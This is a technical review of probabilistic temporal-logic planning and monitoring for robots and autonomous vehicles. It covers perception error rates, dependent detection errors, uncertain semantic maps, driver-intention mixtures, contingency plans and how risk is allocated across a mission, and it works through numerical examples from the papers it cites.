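Badithela and colleagues also varied the classifier's recall, the share of real pedestrians it labels correctly, and its precision, the share of its "pedestrian" labels that are right. Improving one usually worsens the other. With higher recall and lower precision, the car was more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop when nobody was there, which breaks the second rule. Developers of safety-critical systems typically favour recall, but doing so here can't satisfy the whole specification.

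A follow-up thesis chapter, *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, replaces the illustrative table with the errors of a real lidar detector on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded street scenes. The car is still simulated. The detector labelled 14,884 of 23,500 pedestrians correctly, or 63 per cent. Because one table treats near and distant objects alike, the chapter also counts errors separately by distance, and its counts give these rates:

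| Distance | Pedestrians labelled correctly | Vehicles and other obstacles labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 m | 64% | 90% |
| 11–20 m | 66% | 86% |
| 21–30 m | 62% | 77% |
| 31–40 m | 60% | 69% |

Distance makes a large difference for vehicles and obstacles but very little for pedestrians. The detector misses about a third of pedestrians even within ten metres.

Missing one person in a group may not matter, since the car has to stop for the group anyway. The chapter therefore also tests whether the detector gets the statement "there is a pedestrian" right for each distance band. This overstates the performance of a lidar that scans in all directions, because the statement can count as correct when the detector finds someone behind the car but misses someone in front in the same band. Testing the statement separately in patches about as wide as a car avoids this problem. The resulting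 probability of obeying the rules falls between those from the other two methods.

An engineer can also run the calculation backwards to find how accurate the detector must be. In one example, the car must obey the pedestrian rule with probability 0.89 when it starts one unit from the crossing. The detector must then label at least 96 per cent of pedestrians correctly.

With the real detector, the probabilities of obeying the rules were far below the common targets the chapter gives, which range from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁹. The chapter attributes the shortfall partly to using only lidar and partly to ignoring tracking, which follows an object from frame to frame so that one missed detection need not change the plan.

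### Errors in successive frames

The Markov chain also assumes that each label is independent of the one before. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10 per cent of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing three frames in a row is 0.1³, or 0.001. If they are fully dependent, for example because a parked van hides the pedestrian in all three frames, the probability is 0.1, a hundred times higher.

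Partial dependence can be nearly as bad. Suppose 5 per cent of pedestrians are hard to see, perhaps because they wear dark clothes at night, and the detector misses them in 90 per cent of frames. It misses everyone else in 5.8 per cent of frames, so the overall miss rate is still 10 per cent. The probability of three misses in a row is 0.05 × 0.9³ + 0.95 × 0.058³, or about 0.037. For ten misses in a row it is still about 0.017, but it would be one in ten billion if misses were independent. An engineer can't detect this from a confusion matrix, which would be the same in both cases, and has to measure in labelled video how often one miss follows another.

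Dependent errors also limit the evidence that repeated detections provide. With the error rates from the Bayes calculation, each independent report multiplies the odds of a pedestrian by 0.9/0.05 = 18, so three reports raise the probability from 0.01 to 0.98. But if the errors are fully dependent, as when a poster of a person causes the same false alarm in every frame, the probability rises to 0.15 after the first report and stays there.

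Assuming that labels are independent can make a robot look safer than it is when one good detection is enough, and less safe than it is when every label has to be suitable. For example, the car that starts at speed 10 needs ten suitable labels in a row, which has probability 0.09 if the labels are independent. If the classifier gave the same label every time, the car would stop correctly with probability 0.67.

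Khare and colleagues reduce the effect of brief missed detections by averaging each score with those from the neighbouring frames. In their example, a car's scores over four frames are 0.9, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95, and averaging raises the second score to 0.63. But averaging also lowers a pedestrian's score from 0.95 to 0.53 when the pedestrian appears only in the last frame. The method also uses the next frame, which is available in a recorded video but not to a robot that has to act immediately. Averaging can't help when the detector misses a pedestrian in every frame.

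### Maps of uncertain objects

A robot can also combine many observations in a semantic map, which records what each object probably is and where it probably is. *Optimal Temporal Logic Planning in Probabilistic Semantic Maps* (2015) addressed temporal-logic planning on such maps. In *Perception-based Temporal Logic Planning in Uncertain Semantic Maps* (2020; journal version 2022), Kantaros, Kalluraya and colleagues let the robot keep updating the map during the mission.

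Each landmark on their map has a Gaussian distribution for its position and a list of probabilities for its class. They define three kinds of predicate:

- Near a given landmark: P(distance to landmark i ≤ r) ≥ 1 − ε.
- Landmark well located: the determinant of the landmark's position covariance, a measure of its overall spread, is below a limit.
- Near something of class c: the largest value of P(distance to landmark i ≤ r) × P(landmark i has class c), over all landmarks, is at least 1 − ε.

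If a drone is within range of a landmark with probability 0.95 and the landmark is a person with probability 0.9, the product is 0.855. With ε = 0.2, the drone counts as near a person.

The third predicate is riskier in rules about avoiding something. In one simulated mission, a drone must reach a person without going near a pole on the way, with ε at 0.2 for both requirements. Kantaros and colleagues write the second requirement as the negation of "near a pole", which is true only when the product is at least 0.8. The negation holds whenever the product is below 0.8, so the drone may fly where it has a 79 per cent chance of being within 20 centimetres of a pole. To keep that chance below 20 per cent, the designer has to set ε to 0.8 in the pole predicate.

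Taking the largest value can also underestimate the probability that at least one landmark meets the condition. If five landmarks each have an independent 0.15 probability of being a pole within range, the largest value is 0.15, but the probability that at least one is a pole within range is 0.56. This underestimate is cautious when the robot must reach a person but dangerous when it must avoid poles.

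Like the belief-space planners, this planner predicts how observations will shrink the uncertainty about positions. It can't predict what a classifier will output for an image the camera hasn't taken yet, so it keeps the class probabilities fixed while planning. During the mission, the robot updates both, and it replans when the new map no longer allows the planned sequence of events.

In the simulated mission, "person" was the most likely class for the pole on the starting map. The drone flew towards the pole, corrected the class as it came closer, and then turned towards the real person. It replanned five times, compared with none in a run where the starting map had the right classes and nearly correct positions. Predicting the effect of future observations also helped the planner on a simulated map with very uncertain positions, where it found a path in 4.8 seconds and an earlier method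 that kept the map fixed during planning found none.

Kantaros and colleagues don't guarantee that a valid path will exist when the robot has to replan. They also warn that a robot whose sensor range is too short may break the rule before it has mapped a pole.

### Rules about the perception system itself

In the examples so far, the rules are about the robot, and perception outputs are the evidence used to check them. Engineers can also write rules about the perception outputs themselves, such as "an object should not change class from one frame to the next". STL is poorly suited to such rules because it works with a fixed set of signals, while the number of objects varies between images.

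Timed quality temporal logic (TQTL) can refer to "every object in this frame", store the time of a frame, and compare an object's class or confidence with its values later. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, extend it to spatio-temporal perception logic (STPL), which adds relations between regions, such as overlap. Their examples include:

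- A new object gets a class within one second and keeps it until it disappears. TQTL can already express the part about keeping the class.
- The box around each detected car overlaps its own earlier position by at least 10 per cent of its area for at least three frames. This needs STPL.
- Every three-dimensional box contains at least one lidar point. This also needs STPL.

In a sequence from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, an object was labelled a cyclist in the first two frames and a pedestrian in the third, which violates the first requirement. Hekmatnejad and colleagues connect this kind of error to the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle struck a pedestrian. The sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the perception system did not classify her consistently and so could not predict her path.

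Such requirements are useful because a program can often check them without knowing what was really in the scene. But without that knowledge, the program detects inconsistency rather than error. A detector that labels a pedestrian as a cyclist in every frame meets the first requirement, as does one that never detects the pedestrian. Hekmatnejad and colleagues check recordings after a drive, while *PerceMon* (2021) monitors the detector's output as it arrives. An engineer could use online monitoring to make the car slow down whenever the detector's outputs are inconsistent.

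### Predicates from reference images

All these logics depend on a detector that can recognize the classes in the rule. A rule such as "the gripper is not holding the cup" may need a new classifier, with its own training data and errors. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor et al., 2026) proposes a way to avoid needing one.

One method uses an encoder, a neural network that turns each image into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Similar scenes tend to get similar embeddings. An engineer supplies one or more reference images of a condition, and the predicate is true when the current image's embedding is close enough to that of a reference image. The operators "always", "eventually" and "until" then work as usual. In one example, the condition is that the gripper isn't holding an object, and the distance threshold is 0.409.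 Over four frames the distances are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. "Always not holding" fails at the fourth frame because the distance exceeds the threshold, and the gripper has grasped the object in that frame.

The threshold has no natural value, so Kapoor and colleagues choose it using recordings in which they know when the condition held. They either pick the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, or use conformal prediction to favour recall, so that the monitor misses fewer real events but raises more false alarms.

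They tested the first option on a simulated car with 100 recorded trajectories. F1 scores were between 0.80 and 0.85, and the monitor agreed with the true state in more than 96 per cent of time steps. The agreement figure is less impressive than it looks, because a monitor that always answered "no" to the rule about reaching a goal would have agreed in at least 86 per cent of steps. This follows from the tested monitor's precision of 0.87 and recall of 0.83 on that rule, which are compatible with 96 per cent agreement only if the car was at the goal in at most 14 per cent of steps. Switching to the conformal threshold raised recall to 0.93 and lowered precision to 0.79.

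| Test | Embedding predicates, F1 | Best competing method, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Three simulated robot-arm tasks, average | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Simulated sorting of blocks, the hardest of the three | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Recordings of real robot arms, five episodes | 0.81 | 0.39 |

The large gap in the last row is weak evidence about current alternatives, because the competing method was a small vision-language model from 2024, Qwen2-VL with two billion parameters. The embedding monitor found the right order of events in four of the five real episodes and failed in the one whose stages had overlapping embeddings. Adjusting the threshold can't fix that failure, because no single distance separates two conditions whose embeddings overlap.

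Kapoor and colleagues use these predicates to monitor a robot, not to plan its movements. A planner would have to predict the embeddings of images that the camera hasn't taken yet. The distance between two embeddings also isn't a probability, so an engineer can't choose an ε for it without first measuring how often the condition holds at each distance.

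## How can another agent's intention enter the rule?

A driver approaching a junction may intend to go left or right. Unlike a wind speed or the position of a wall, this latent quantity has only a few possible values. The forecast of the car's motion is therefore a mixture, with one group of likely paths for each intention. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Recursively Feasible Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control under Gaussian Mixture Model Uncertainty*, write the distribution of the uncertain parameter α as

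p(α) = Σ π_k N(μ_k, Σ_k)

where π_k is the probability of intention k. The mean μ_k and covariance Σ_k describe α if the driver has that intention.

A single Gaussian with the same overall mean and variance is a poor substitute for a mixture over intentions. Suppose a car will end up about 3 metres to the left or right of a centre line, with equal probability and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres around each position. The fitted Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 3.04 metres, so it peaks on the centre line, where the car will almost certainly not be. It gives a 26 per cent chance of finding the car within a metre of the line, when the correct chance is 0.003 per cent.

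Fitting a single Gaussian to two possible intentions merely makes the robot avoid an empty space when they are equally likely, but it can be dangerous when they are not. Suppose the car stays in its lane with probability 0.9 and moves 4 metres towards the robot with probability 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres around each position. The fitted Gaussian has a mean of 0.4 metres and a standard deviation of 1.3 metres, so a robot 2.54 metres away appears to meet a 95 per cent safety rule (ignoring the size of both vehicles). But nearly every lane change would carry the car past that point, so the real risk is about 10 per cent. Applying the rule to the mixture itself would require a distance of 4 metres.

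PrSTL is defined for any distribution of α, but its cone constraints require a Gaussian. If α follows a mixture with one component for each intention, the probability that an inequality holds is the average of its probabilities under each intention, weighted by π_k.

### Merging in front of another car

Suppose a robot car plans to merge in front of another car, and its rule allows a violation probability of at most ε = 0.05. The merge is safe only if the other driver yields, which has probability 0.9. The violation probability is therefore at least 0.1, so the plan fails the rule.

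Then the other car slows down. Suppose a driver who intends to yield slows within the next second with probability 0.8, and a driver who doesn't intend to yield slows with probability 0.2, perhaps because of a bend ahead. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply with odds:

1. Before the car slows, the odds of yielding are 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1.
2. Slowing is four times as likely if the driver intends to yield, so the odds become 36 to 1.
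3. The probability that the driver won't yield is now 1/37, or 2.7 per cent.

The merge can now pass, but it needs a larger margin than usual. The chance that the other car does not yield uses up 2.7 of the 5 per cent, which leaves about 2.3 per cent for errors in predicting where the car will be if it does yield. The robot must stay 1.98 standard deviations from that predicted position instead of 1.645.

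If the other car keeps its speed, the probability of not yielding rises to 31 per cent. The car has a 74 per cent chance of slowing under the model, so a robot that waits a second has about the same chance of being able to merge. If the car is still slowing a second later, the robot shouldn't multiply the odds by four again, because the two observations, like repeated camera detections, aren't independent.

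The example assumes the robot already has a list of intentions. In *Data-Driven Trajectory Prediction via Probabilistic Modes and Constrained Optimization*, Li, Balaci and colleagues (2026) derive such a list by sorting recorded drives into 12 clusters of similar paths. For a new car, they predict one path per cluster, each a weighted average of recorded paths that fits the car's motion so far.

They also tried to use STL to improve these forecasts. A neural network finds a formula that describes each cluster, such as one meaning "turn left". A generative model then draws 500 possible futures for the car. A predicate's estimated probability at a given time is the share of those futures in which it holds. The predictor adjusts each path to agree with the predicates' likely truth values. This use of predicates to shape the forecast differs from PrSTL, where the forecast determines whether a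 predicate is true.

Li and colleagues tested the method on data from CARLA, a driving simulator, and measured the mean squared error of the closest of the 12 predicted paths:

| Forecast | Error |
|---|---|
| Generative model alone | 0.79 |
| Clusters, without STL | 0.36 |
| Clusters, with the true predicate values | 0.20 |
| Clusters, with estimated predicate values | 0.48 |

STL improved the forecast only when the predictor was given the true predicate values, which a robot on the road wouldn't have. Estimated values made the forecast worse, probably because they came from a generative model that was a weaker predictor than the clusters. The error measure also ignores the probabilities of the intentions. A predictor could score perfectly while assigning a 10 per cent chance of yielding to a driver who usually yields, and a probabilistic rule depends on that probability.

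### Three ways to write the rule

In *Efficient Hybrid Hard-Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC for Driving under Multimodal Uncertainty*, Manas and Paschke (2026) account for other vehicles' possible intentions by planning a single path that must keep a minimum distance from every predicted path of every other vehicle. The minimum distance and the speed limit are hard constraints, while extra clearance is a preference that the controller can trade against progress. In simulations of six highway and intersection scenarios, their planner had no collisions or rule violations and succeeded more often than the other planners tested.

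The drawback of this approach is excess caution. The distance rule doesn't use the intentions' probabilities, so a 1 per cent intention restricts the car as much as a 90 per cent one. An engineer can drop intentions below a cutoff, but a 5 per cent cutoff would drop four intentions at 4 per cent each, and the car would ignore a combined probability of 16 per cent. Capping the total probability of the dropped intentions avoids this. Each intention is also represented by a single path with no spread, so the minimum distance has to be large enough to cover a driver who yields a little later than predicted.

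Ren and colleagues limit the average risk across the driver's possible intentions. They divide the allowed risk ε so that Σ π_k ε_k = ε, where π_k is the probability of intention k and ε_k is the violation probability allowed if the driver has that intention. After the other car slows in the merging example, ε_k could be 1 for "won't yield", which is now unlikely, and 0.024 for "yields". Cone constraints are convex only for ε_k up to 0.5, so the solver would need a 0/1 variable to switch off the constraint for "won't yield". If the engineer sets every ε_k to 0.05 instead, the robot must again be safe under every intention.

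A plan can meet a limit on risk averaged over the driver's possible intentions even if it is certain to fail under an unlikely one. Conditional Value-at-Risk also counts the size of a violation, so a constraint on it would rule out a merge that left a metre to spare if the driver yielded but fell 3 metres short if not. Ren, Ahn and Kamgarpour (2025) develop both chance constraints and Conditional Value-at-Risk constraints in *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty*, including for mixtures estimated from a limited number of samples. In a small numerical comparison, they found that Conditional Value-at-Risk could be excessively cautious with several possible intentions, and they chose chance constraints for their driving controller.

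A single path that is safe under every intention may not exist. When Ren and colleagues used a learned predictor on data from real intersections, its forecasts of a vehicle's position four seconds later varied by up to 28 metres. A contingency plan therefore has a shared first segment and then a separate branch for each intention. *CoPlanner* (2025) defines the branching time as the moment when the branches separate. Hardy and Campbell had already used paths with a shared initial segment in 2013, according to the review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

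In the merging example, the robot could drive alongside the gap for a second, merge if the other car slows, and drop back if it doesn't. It would merge 74 per cent of the time. The driver would slow without intending to yield in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 per cent of cases, so the whole strategy meets the 5 per cent limit when its risk is calculated before the robot has observed anything. A robot that replans a single path every second can also merge once the other car slows, but only if it is still next to the gap. If its single path has to account for both intentions, it may already have braked and missed the gap.

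| Rule | Before the other car slows | After it slows | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe under every intention above 5% | Don't merge | Merge, ignoring the other intention | Caution, and abrupt changes at the cutoff |
| Safe on average, ε = 0.05 | Don't merge | Merge with a larger margin | May approve certain failure under an unlikely intention |
| Branching plan | Stay beside the gap, with room to drop back | Merge | Computation, and a signal must arrive before the branching time |

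Branching takes a lot of computation when there are many vehicles. Four cars with two possible intentions each have 16 joint futures, and ten cars have 1,024. The single-path planner of Manas and Paschke needs only one set of constraints for each car's intention, so eight for the four cars. In *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026), a planner that could branch at four different times overtook safely in a simulated manoeuvre with 16 futures, while a version with only one branching time failed to finish. But the median solving time was 2.14 seconds, which is too long for a car that has to replan several times a second.

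Manas and Paschke's method of waiting for evidence takes less computation. When another vehicle is within 9 metres and its two most likely intentions differ in probability by less than 0.25, their controller can skip planning for a tenth of a second. During that time it applies a control that a simple check has found to preserve the minimum distance.

### When a person doesn't fit the model

A robot's list of intentions can be incomplete. Someone crossing a room may be heading for a place that isn't on the list, or may walk around a coffee spill that the robot can't see. The robot then predicts the wrong path, whichever intention on the list it assumes.

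In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), the robot also estimates how well its model fits the person. The model gives each possible step u a score Q(u) for how well it serves the presumed goal, and predicts the step with probability proportional to exp(βQ(u)). With a large β, the person is predicted to take the highest-scoring step almost always, while β = 0 makes every step equally likely. Fisac and colleagues treat β as the robot's confidence in its model, although cognitive scientists usually treat it as a measure of the person's rationality.

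Suppose that a step towards the goal scores 0, a step sideways −1 and a step away −2. With β = 10, the model gives a sideways step a probability of 0.00005, but with β = 0.05 the probability is 0.33. If the person steps sideways once, Bayes' rule shifts the odds towards the lower β by a factor of about 7,000. The forecast then spreads out in all directions, and the robot keeps farther away. Older observations gradually lose weight, so the robot can regain confidence when the person becomes predictable again.

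Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter with a collision limit of 1 per cent. They compared the adaptive method with fixed values of β:

- When people walked straight to a known goal, all the methods performed about equally well.
- When people avoided a spill that the robot didn't know about, the adaptive robot generally kept a greater distance and also reached its goal sooner.
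- When people walked to an unknown goal, the distances were similar, but the adaptive robot was several seconds faster.

They also flew a small quadcopter around a real person as a demonstration.

In the spill test, the robot with a fixed low confidence surprisingly came closer to people than the adaptive one. One possible reason is that a low-confidence model predicts a random walk, in which the person picks a new direction at every step, rather than a purposeful walk in an unknown direction. Someone moving at 1 metre per second gets 3 metres away in three seconds by walking straight, but typically only about 1.2 metres away by choosing a random direction every half second. A wide forecast can therefore still give too little probability to where a determined person will be.

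Early versions of this method were slow. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) run it on a graphics processor in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*. They keep a joint belief over the person's goal and β, and simulate 8,192 possible futures in parallel. This produces about 125 forecasts per second for one person. They report a speed-up of 300 times over an ordinary processor, but most of this comes from comparing compiled code with uncompiled code. When both processors run compiled code, the speed-up in their timings is about 29 times.

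Lu and colleagues tested the method on a real wheeled robot in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres with up to five people. With five people and 21 possible goals, the robot still received 11 forecasts per second, slightly more than its planner needed. At first the robot was too cautious, because the forecasts filled most of the free space. Lu and colleagues solved this by ruling out fast movement for anyone who was standing still, but this makes the forecast overconfident when that person suddenly starts walking. There were some near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and a mismatch between the model and real behaviour. They don't report how many, so the experiment shows that the method can run among people in real time but not how safe it is.

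### When the plan changes the forecast

Lu and colleagues also noticed that people often changed their behaviour in response to the robot. Fisac and colleagues had assumed that people would not react to the robot, and they used replayed recordings of people, who could not react to it.

A learned forecast describes how people behaved given what was around them when the data were recorded. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026), for example, trains its human model on pedestrian data with no robots present, although its theory allows for people reacting to a robot. In the merging example, the 0.9 probability of yielding may come from recordings of human drivers who pushed into gaps. If the robot approaches more timidly, fewer drivers may yield.

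Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives an example in which ignoring the reaction reverses the decision. A car travels at 15 metres per second, and a group of pedestrians is on the pavement 25 metres ahead. With probability 0.001, someone will step into the road whatever the car does. With probability 0.009, someone will cross if the car slows at all, because they take this as a sign that it is yielding. With probability 0.01, someone will cross only if the car brakes harder than 3 m/s². Wongpiromsarn measures the severity of a collision by the square of the car's speed on impact:

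| Car's plan | Probability of a collision | Severity if it happens | Expected severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.001 | 225 | 0.225 |
| Brake gently, at 1 m/s² | 0.010 | 175 | 1.75 |
| Brake hard, at 4.5 m/s², and stop | 0 | – | 0 |
| Keep speed and move 1 m sideways | 0 | – | 0 |

Gentle braking makes a collision less severe but ten times as likely, so the expected severity is nearly eight times as high as at constant speed. A forecast that ignored the reaction would give both plans a collision probability of 0.001. Gentle braking would then have an expected severity of 0.175 and appear safer. The probabilities are invented, and Wongpiromsarn ran no experiment, but the example shows why a forecast has to depend on the robot's plan.

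One remedy is to use the new plan, record how others respond, and measure the forecast errors again. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, repeat this until the safety margin stops changing. They use conformal prediction, which sets the margin from past errors. In simulations, they compared this with setting the margin once, before the robot began to use it:

| Test | Target for positions outside the predicted zone | Margin set once | Repeated, with the predictor retrained |
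|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 15% | 0.3% | 4.1% |
| Three agents | 10% | 40.4% | 7.1% |

Reactions can therefore make a margin either too large or too small. With two agents, the margin set once was so cautious that the agents sometimes blocked each other, and the robot completed its task in 90.5 per cent of runs, against 97 per cent with the repeated method. With three agents, the margin set once was too small and missed its target by a factor of four. Retraining the predictor also mattered, because when Binny and Dixit updated only the margin in the three-agent test, it settled after four rounds but began to change again if they continued.

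The robot still has to operate before the process has settled. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, therefore add an allowance for every change of plan:

new margin ≥ error bound measured under the old plan + sensitivity × size of the change

The sensitivity is a limit on how far other agents' paths can shift when the robot's controls change by one unit. If the measured bound is 0.5 metres, the sensitivity is 0.2 and the controls change by 1, the new margin must be at least 0.7 metres. Since the new plan depends on the margin, the method must find a margin and a plan that together satisfy this inequality. It also needs a first plan that is already safe.

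Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated an encounter between a car and a pedestrian, deliberately using a predictor that did not account for the pedestrian's tendency to move away from the car. The target was for 90 per cent of the pedestrian's paths to stay within the predicted zone, and with the allowance, the method met it while the margin shrank. When they remeasured the errors after each change but left out the allowance, the share of paths within the zone fell to nearly zero in the early rounds. A second simulation, with six quadcopters, is weaker evidence for the allowance because no method had any collisions, and the other quadcopters had been trained to avoid collisions.

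The method assumes that small changes in the robot's motion cause only small changes in other people's motion, but this often isn't true when intentions are involved. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a pedestrian stays on the pavement if the car brakes at 2.9 m/s² but walks into the road if it brakes at 3.1 m/s². No useful sensitivity limit covers such a jump, so an engineer would need a separate forecast for each intention, with probabilities that depend on the robot's plan.

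### Ranking rules that conflict

In Wongpiromsarn's example, every plan has a drawback. Keeping speed carries a small risk of hitting someone, braking hard is uncomfortable and holds up traffic, and moving sideways takes the car out of its lane position. An STL formula that joins all the rules with "and" gives them equal importance, and if no plan satisfies them all, the solver returns no plan.

A rulebook ranks the rules instead. In the example, avoiding pedestrians comes first and keeping to the lane second. Traffic flow and passenger comfort come below these, with no ranking between them. Each rule also has a risk measure, such as the expected value or Conditional Value-at-Risk, and a threshold below which any risk counts as zero. Plan A is at least as good as plan B if, for every rule on which A does worse, A does better on some higher-ranked rule. Wongpiromsarn proves that these comparisons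 never form a cycle in which A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A.

Because the top rule has a threshold, it doesn't determine the plan alone. If the limit on collision probability is 0.001, keeping speed is the best plan because it breaks none of the other rules. With any lower limit, the car has to brake hard or move sideways. It moves sideways if the lane rule allows a deviation of one metre, and brakes otherwise.

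Ranking the rules lets the controller choose a plan even when no plan satisfies every rule, and an engineer can trace the choice to particular rules and thresholds. However, there isn't yet an efficient planner for every risk measure. Existing planning algorithms for rulebooks work with expected values and with violations that add up along a path, so they don't directly cover a rulebook that uses Conditional Value-at-Risk.

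## Does 95% at each moment mean 95% for the whole mission?

A 95% probability of safety at each moment does not generally mean 95% for the whole mission. As Sadigh and Kapoor define PrSTL, an "always" rule with ε = 0.05 requires each moment, taken separately, to be safe with probability above 0.95. Suppose a drone flies along a wall for 20 seconds at the smallest distance the rule allows, and the controller checks the rule once a second. If an independent gust decides the result of each check, the drone passes all 20 with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. It therefore comes too close to the wall on almost two flights in three, even though it satisfies the PrSTL formula.

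A fixed unknown, such as the position of a wall or the height of a ceiling, doesn't have this effect. If that is the only source of error, the whole flight is safe with probability 0.95. Most flights have both kinds of error. If half the variance comes from a fixed unknown and half from a new gust at each check, the probability of passing all 20 checks is 0.66.

Let ε_t be the probability of a violation at step t. Whatever the dependence between the steps, the probability of a safe run lies between two bounds:

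1 − (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N) ≤ P(safe at every step) ≤ 1 − (largest ε_t)

The upper bound holds because a run can't be safer than its riskiest moment. The lower bound comes from the union bound, also called Boole's inequality, which says that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities. For 20 steps, each with a 0.05 probability of failure, that sum is 1, so the probability that the whole run is safe lies between 0 and 0.95. It is 0 in the example of the truck that is certain to cut across the lane during exactly one of the seconds.

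Most safety rules use "always", but rules that use "eventually" don't have this problem. If the drone is at its landing pad with probability above 0.95 at one particular moment, the probability that it reaches the pad during the run is also above 0.95.

The figure of 0.36 also assumes that the drone is at the limit at every check. If it is at the limit at only three of the 20 checks and has plenty of room at the others, it passes all 20 with probability 0.95³, or about 0.86.

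### Dividing the risk among the steps

The simplest fix is to choose a violation probability Δ for the whole run and divide it equally among the time steps. If Δ is 0.05 and the run has 20 steps, each step gets an ε of 0.0025. With a Gaussian error, the margin grows from 1.645 to 2.81 standard deviations. A drone whose error has a standard deviation of 0.25 metres must then stay 0.70 metres from the limit instead of 0.41.

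With independent gusts, dividing the risk is almost exactly right, since 0.9975²⁰ is 0.951. With a fixed ceiling, the extra 29 centimetres are unnecessary, because the probability of breaking the rule over the whole flight would be 0.0025 when 0.05 was acceptable. Wang and Gros (2021) make this objection in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, arguing that limits on each step ignore the correlation between violations at different times, and that dividing the risk corrects for this only by being very conservative on long missions.

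How conservative it is depends on what the engineer knows about the error. If only the mean and variance are known, the margin has to be √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations, a factor that Safaoui, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Bounded Temporal Logic Control of Continuous-Time Stochastic Systems*, use in their controller. For Δ = 0.05, the two margins grow at very different rates:

| Steps | ε for each step | Margin for a Gaussian error | Margin if only mean and variance are known |
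|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.645 standard deviations | 4.36 standard deviations |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 2.81 | 20.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 3.89 | 141 |

A Gaussian model makes long missions look feasible because its tails are thin. Without that assumption, dividing the risk over 1,000 steps would keep most robots from moving. The number of steps is also partly an arbitrary software choice. A controller that checks twice as often has to halve ε, even though the flight and its dangers are the same.

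### Giving more risk to the difficult steps

Equal shares waste risk on easy steps. A drone crossing an open field can't use its share, while the same drone squeezing past a pillar could use more. Jha and colleagues therefore added a method for redistributing risk to C2TL. Its sum runs over time steps as well as obstacles, so it limits the risk of a whole planned path, which C2TL's own semantics don't do. The method works as follows:

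1. Give every constraint an equal share of the risk and find the best plan.
2. Separate the active constraints, where the plan is right at the limit, from those with room to spare.
3. Reduce the share of each constraint with room to spare to halfway between its present share and the risk the plan actually takes there.
4. Divide the risk this frees equally among the active constraints.
5. Find the best plan again. Stop when the cost improves by less than 1 per cent, or when all or none of the constraints are active.

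The old plan still satisfies the new limits, so the minimized objective can't rise. Suppose Δ = 0.05 and two of the 20 steps are beside a pillar, while the other 18 each have an actual risk of only 0.0001. The first round lowers the risk share of each of those 18 steps from 0.0025 to 0.0013 and raises the share of each step beside the pillar to 0.0133. The margin at the pillar falls from 2.81 to 2.22 standard deviations. If the rest of the plan stays the same, further rounds bring it close to 1.98.

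In Jha and colleagues' simulated example, a vehicle crossed a map with uncertain obstacles under a total risk of 0.01. Redistributing the risk shortened the path by 6 per cent. This took four rounds and 119 seconds, which is acceptable for planning a route in advance but not for steering. The printed algorithm has two errors that need correcting before use. It computes the freed risk as the new share minus the old one, which is negative and would tighten the active constraints. The test for the 1 per cent improvement is also reversed, so it would never stop a run whose objective value keeps falling.

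Redistributing risk between steps doesn't make the sum itself less cautious. The sum is exact only when no two of the events can happen together; Jha and colleagues incorrectly write that it is exact when the events are independent. For two independent risks of 0.05, the difference is tiny (the sum is 0.10 and the true probability is 0.0975). The difference is large when one fixed error causes trouble at many steps, because the sum counts that error once for every step. A path that stays beside one uncertain wall for 20 steps still needs a margin of 2.81 standard deviations, because every step is equally difficult and moving risk between them doesn't help.

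### When the plan keeps changing

The sums so far cover one plan, but a receding-horizon controller makes a new plan at every step. Suppose a mission has 200 steps, and each plan covers 20 of them and is allowed a total risk of 0.05. After every safe step, the controller plans again with the full 0.05 available, and no constraint limits the risk over the whole mission.

Only the steps that the robot carries out count towards the mission's risk. With equal shares, the first step of each plan has a risk of at most 0.0025, so 200 of them add up to at most 0.5. This guarantees at least a 50 per cent chance of success over 200 steps, but guarantees nothing over 400. Unequal shares can make this worse, since a plan may assign nearly all of its 0.05 to its first step. To keep Δ at 0.05 over 200 steps, an engineer has to cap the risk of each first step at 0.00025, a Gaussian margin of 3.48 standard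 deviations. The controller must also find a valid plan every time it plans.

In *Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Constraints* (2017), Farahani, Majumdar and colleagues instead keep the end of the plan fixed. The controller first plans the whole mission of N steps, then the remaining N − 1, and so on. Each time, it fills in the states it has already observed and requires the whole STL formula to hold with probability at least 1 − Δ/N. Farahani and colleagues prove that the run then satisfies the formula with probability at least 1 − Δ, provided all N optimisations have solutions.

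That condition matters more than the division by N. The last optimisation takes all the earlier states into account, so its limit alone keeps the probability that a run gets that far and then breaks the rule to at most Δ/N. The theorem doesn't cover runs in which the controller gets stuck on the way. For those runs, Farahani and colleagues suggest repeating the previous control input and trying again at the next step, but this has no guarantee.

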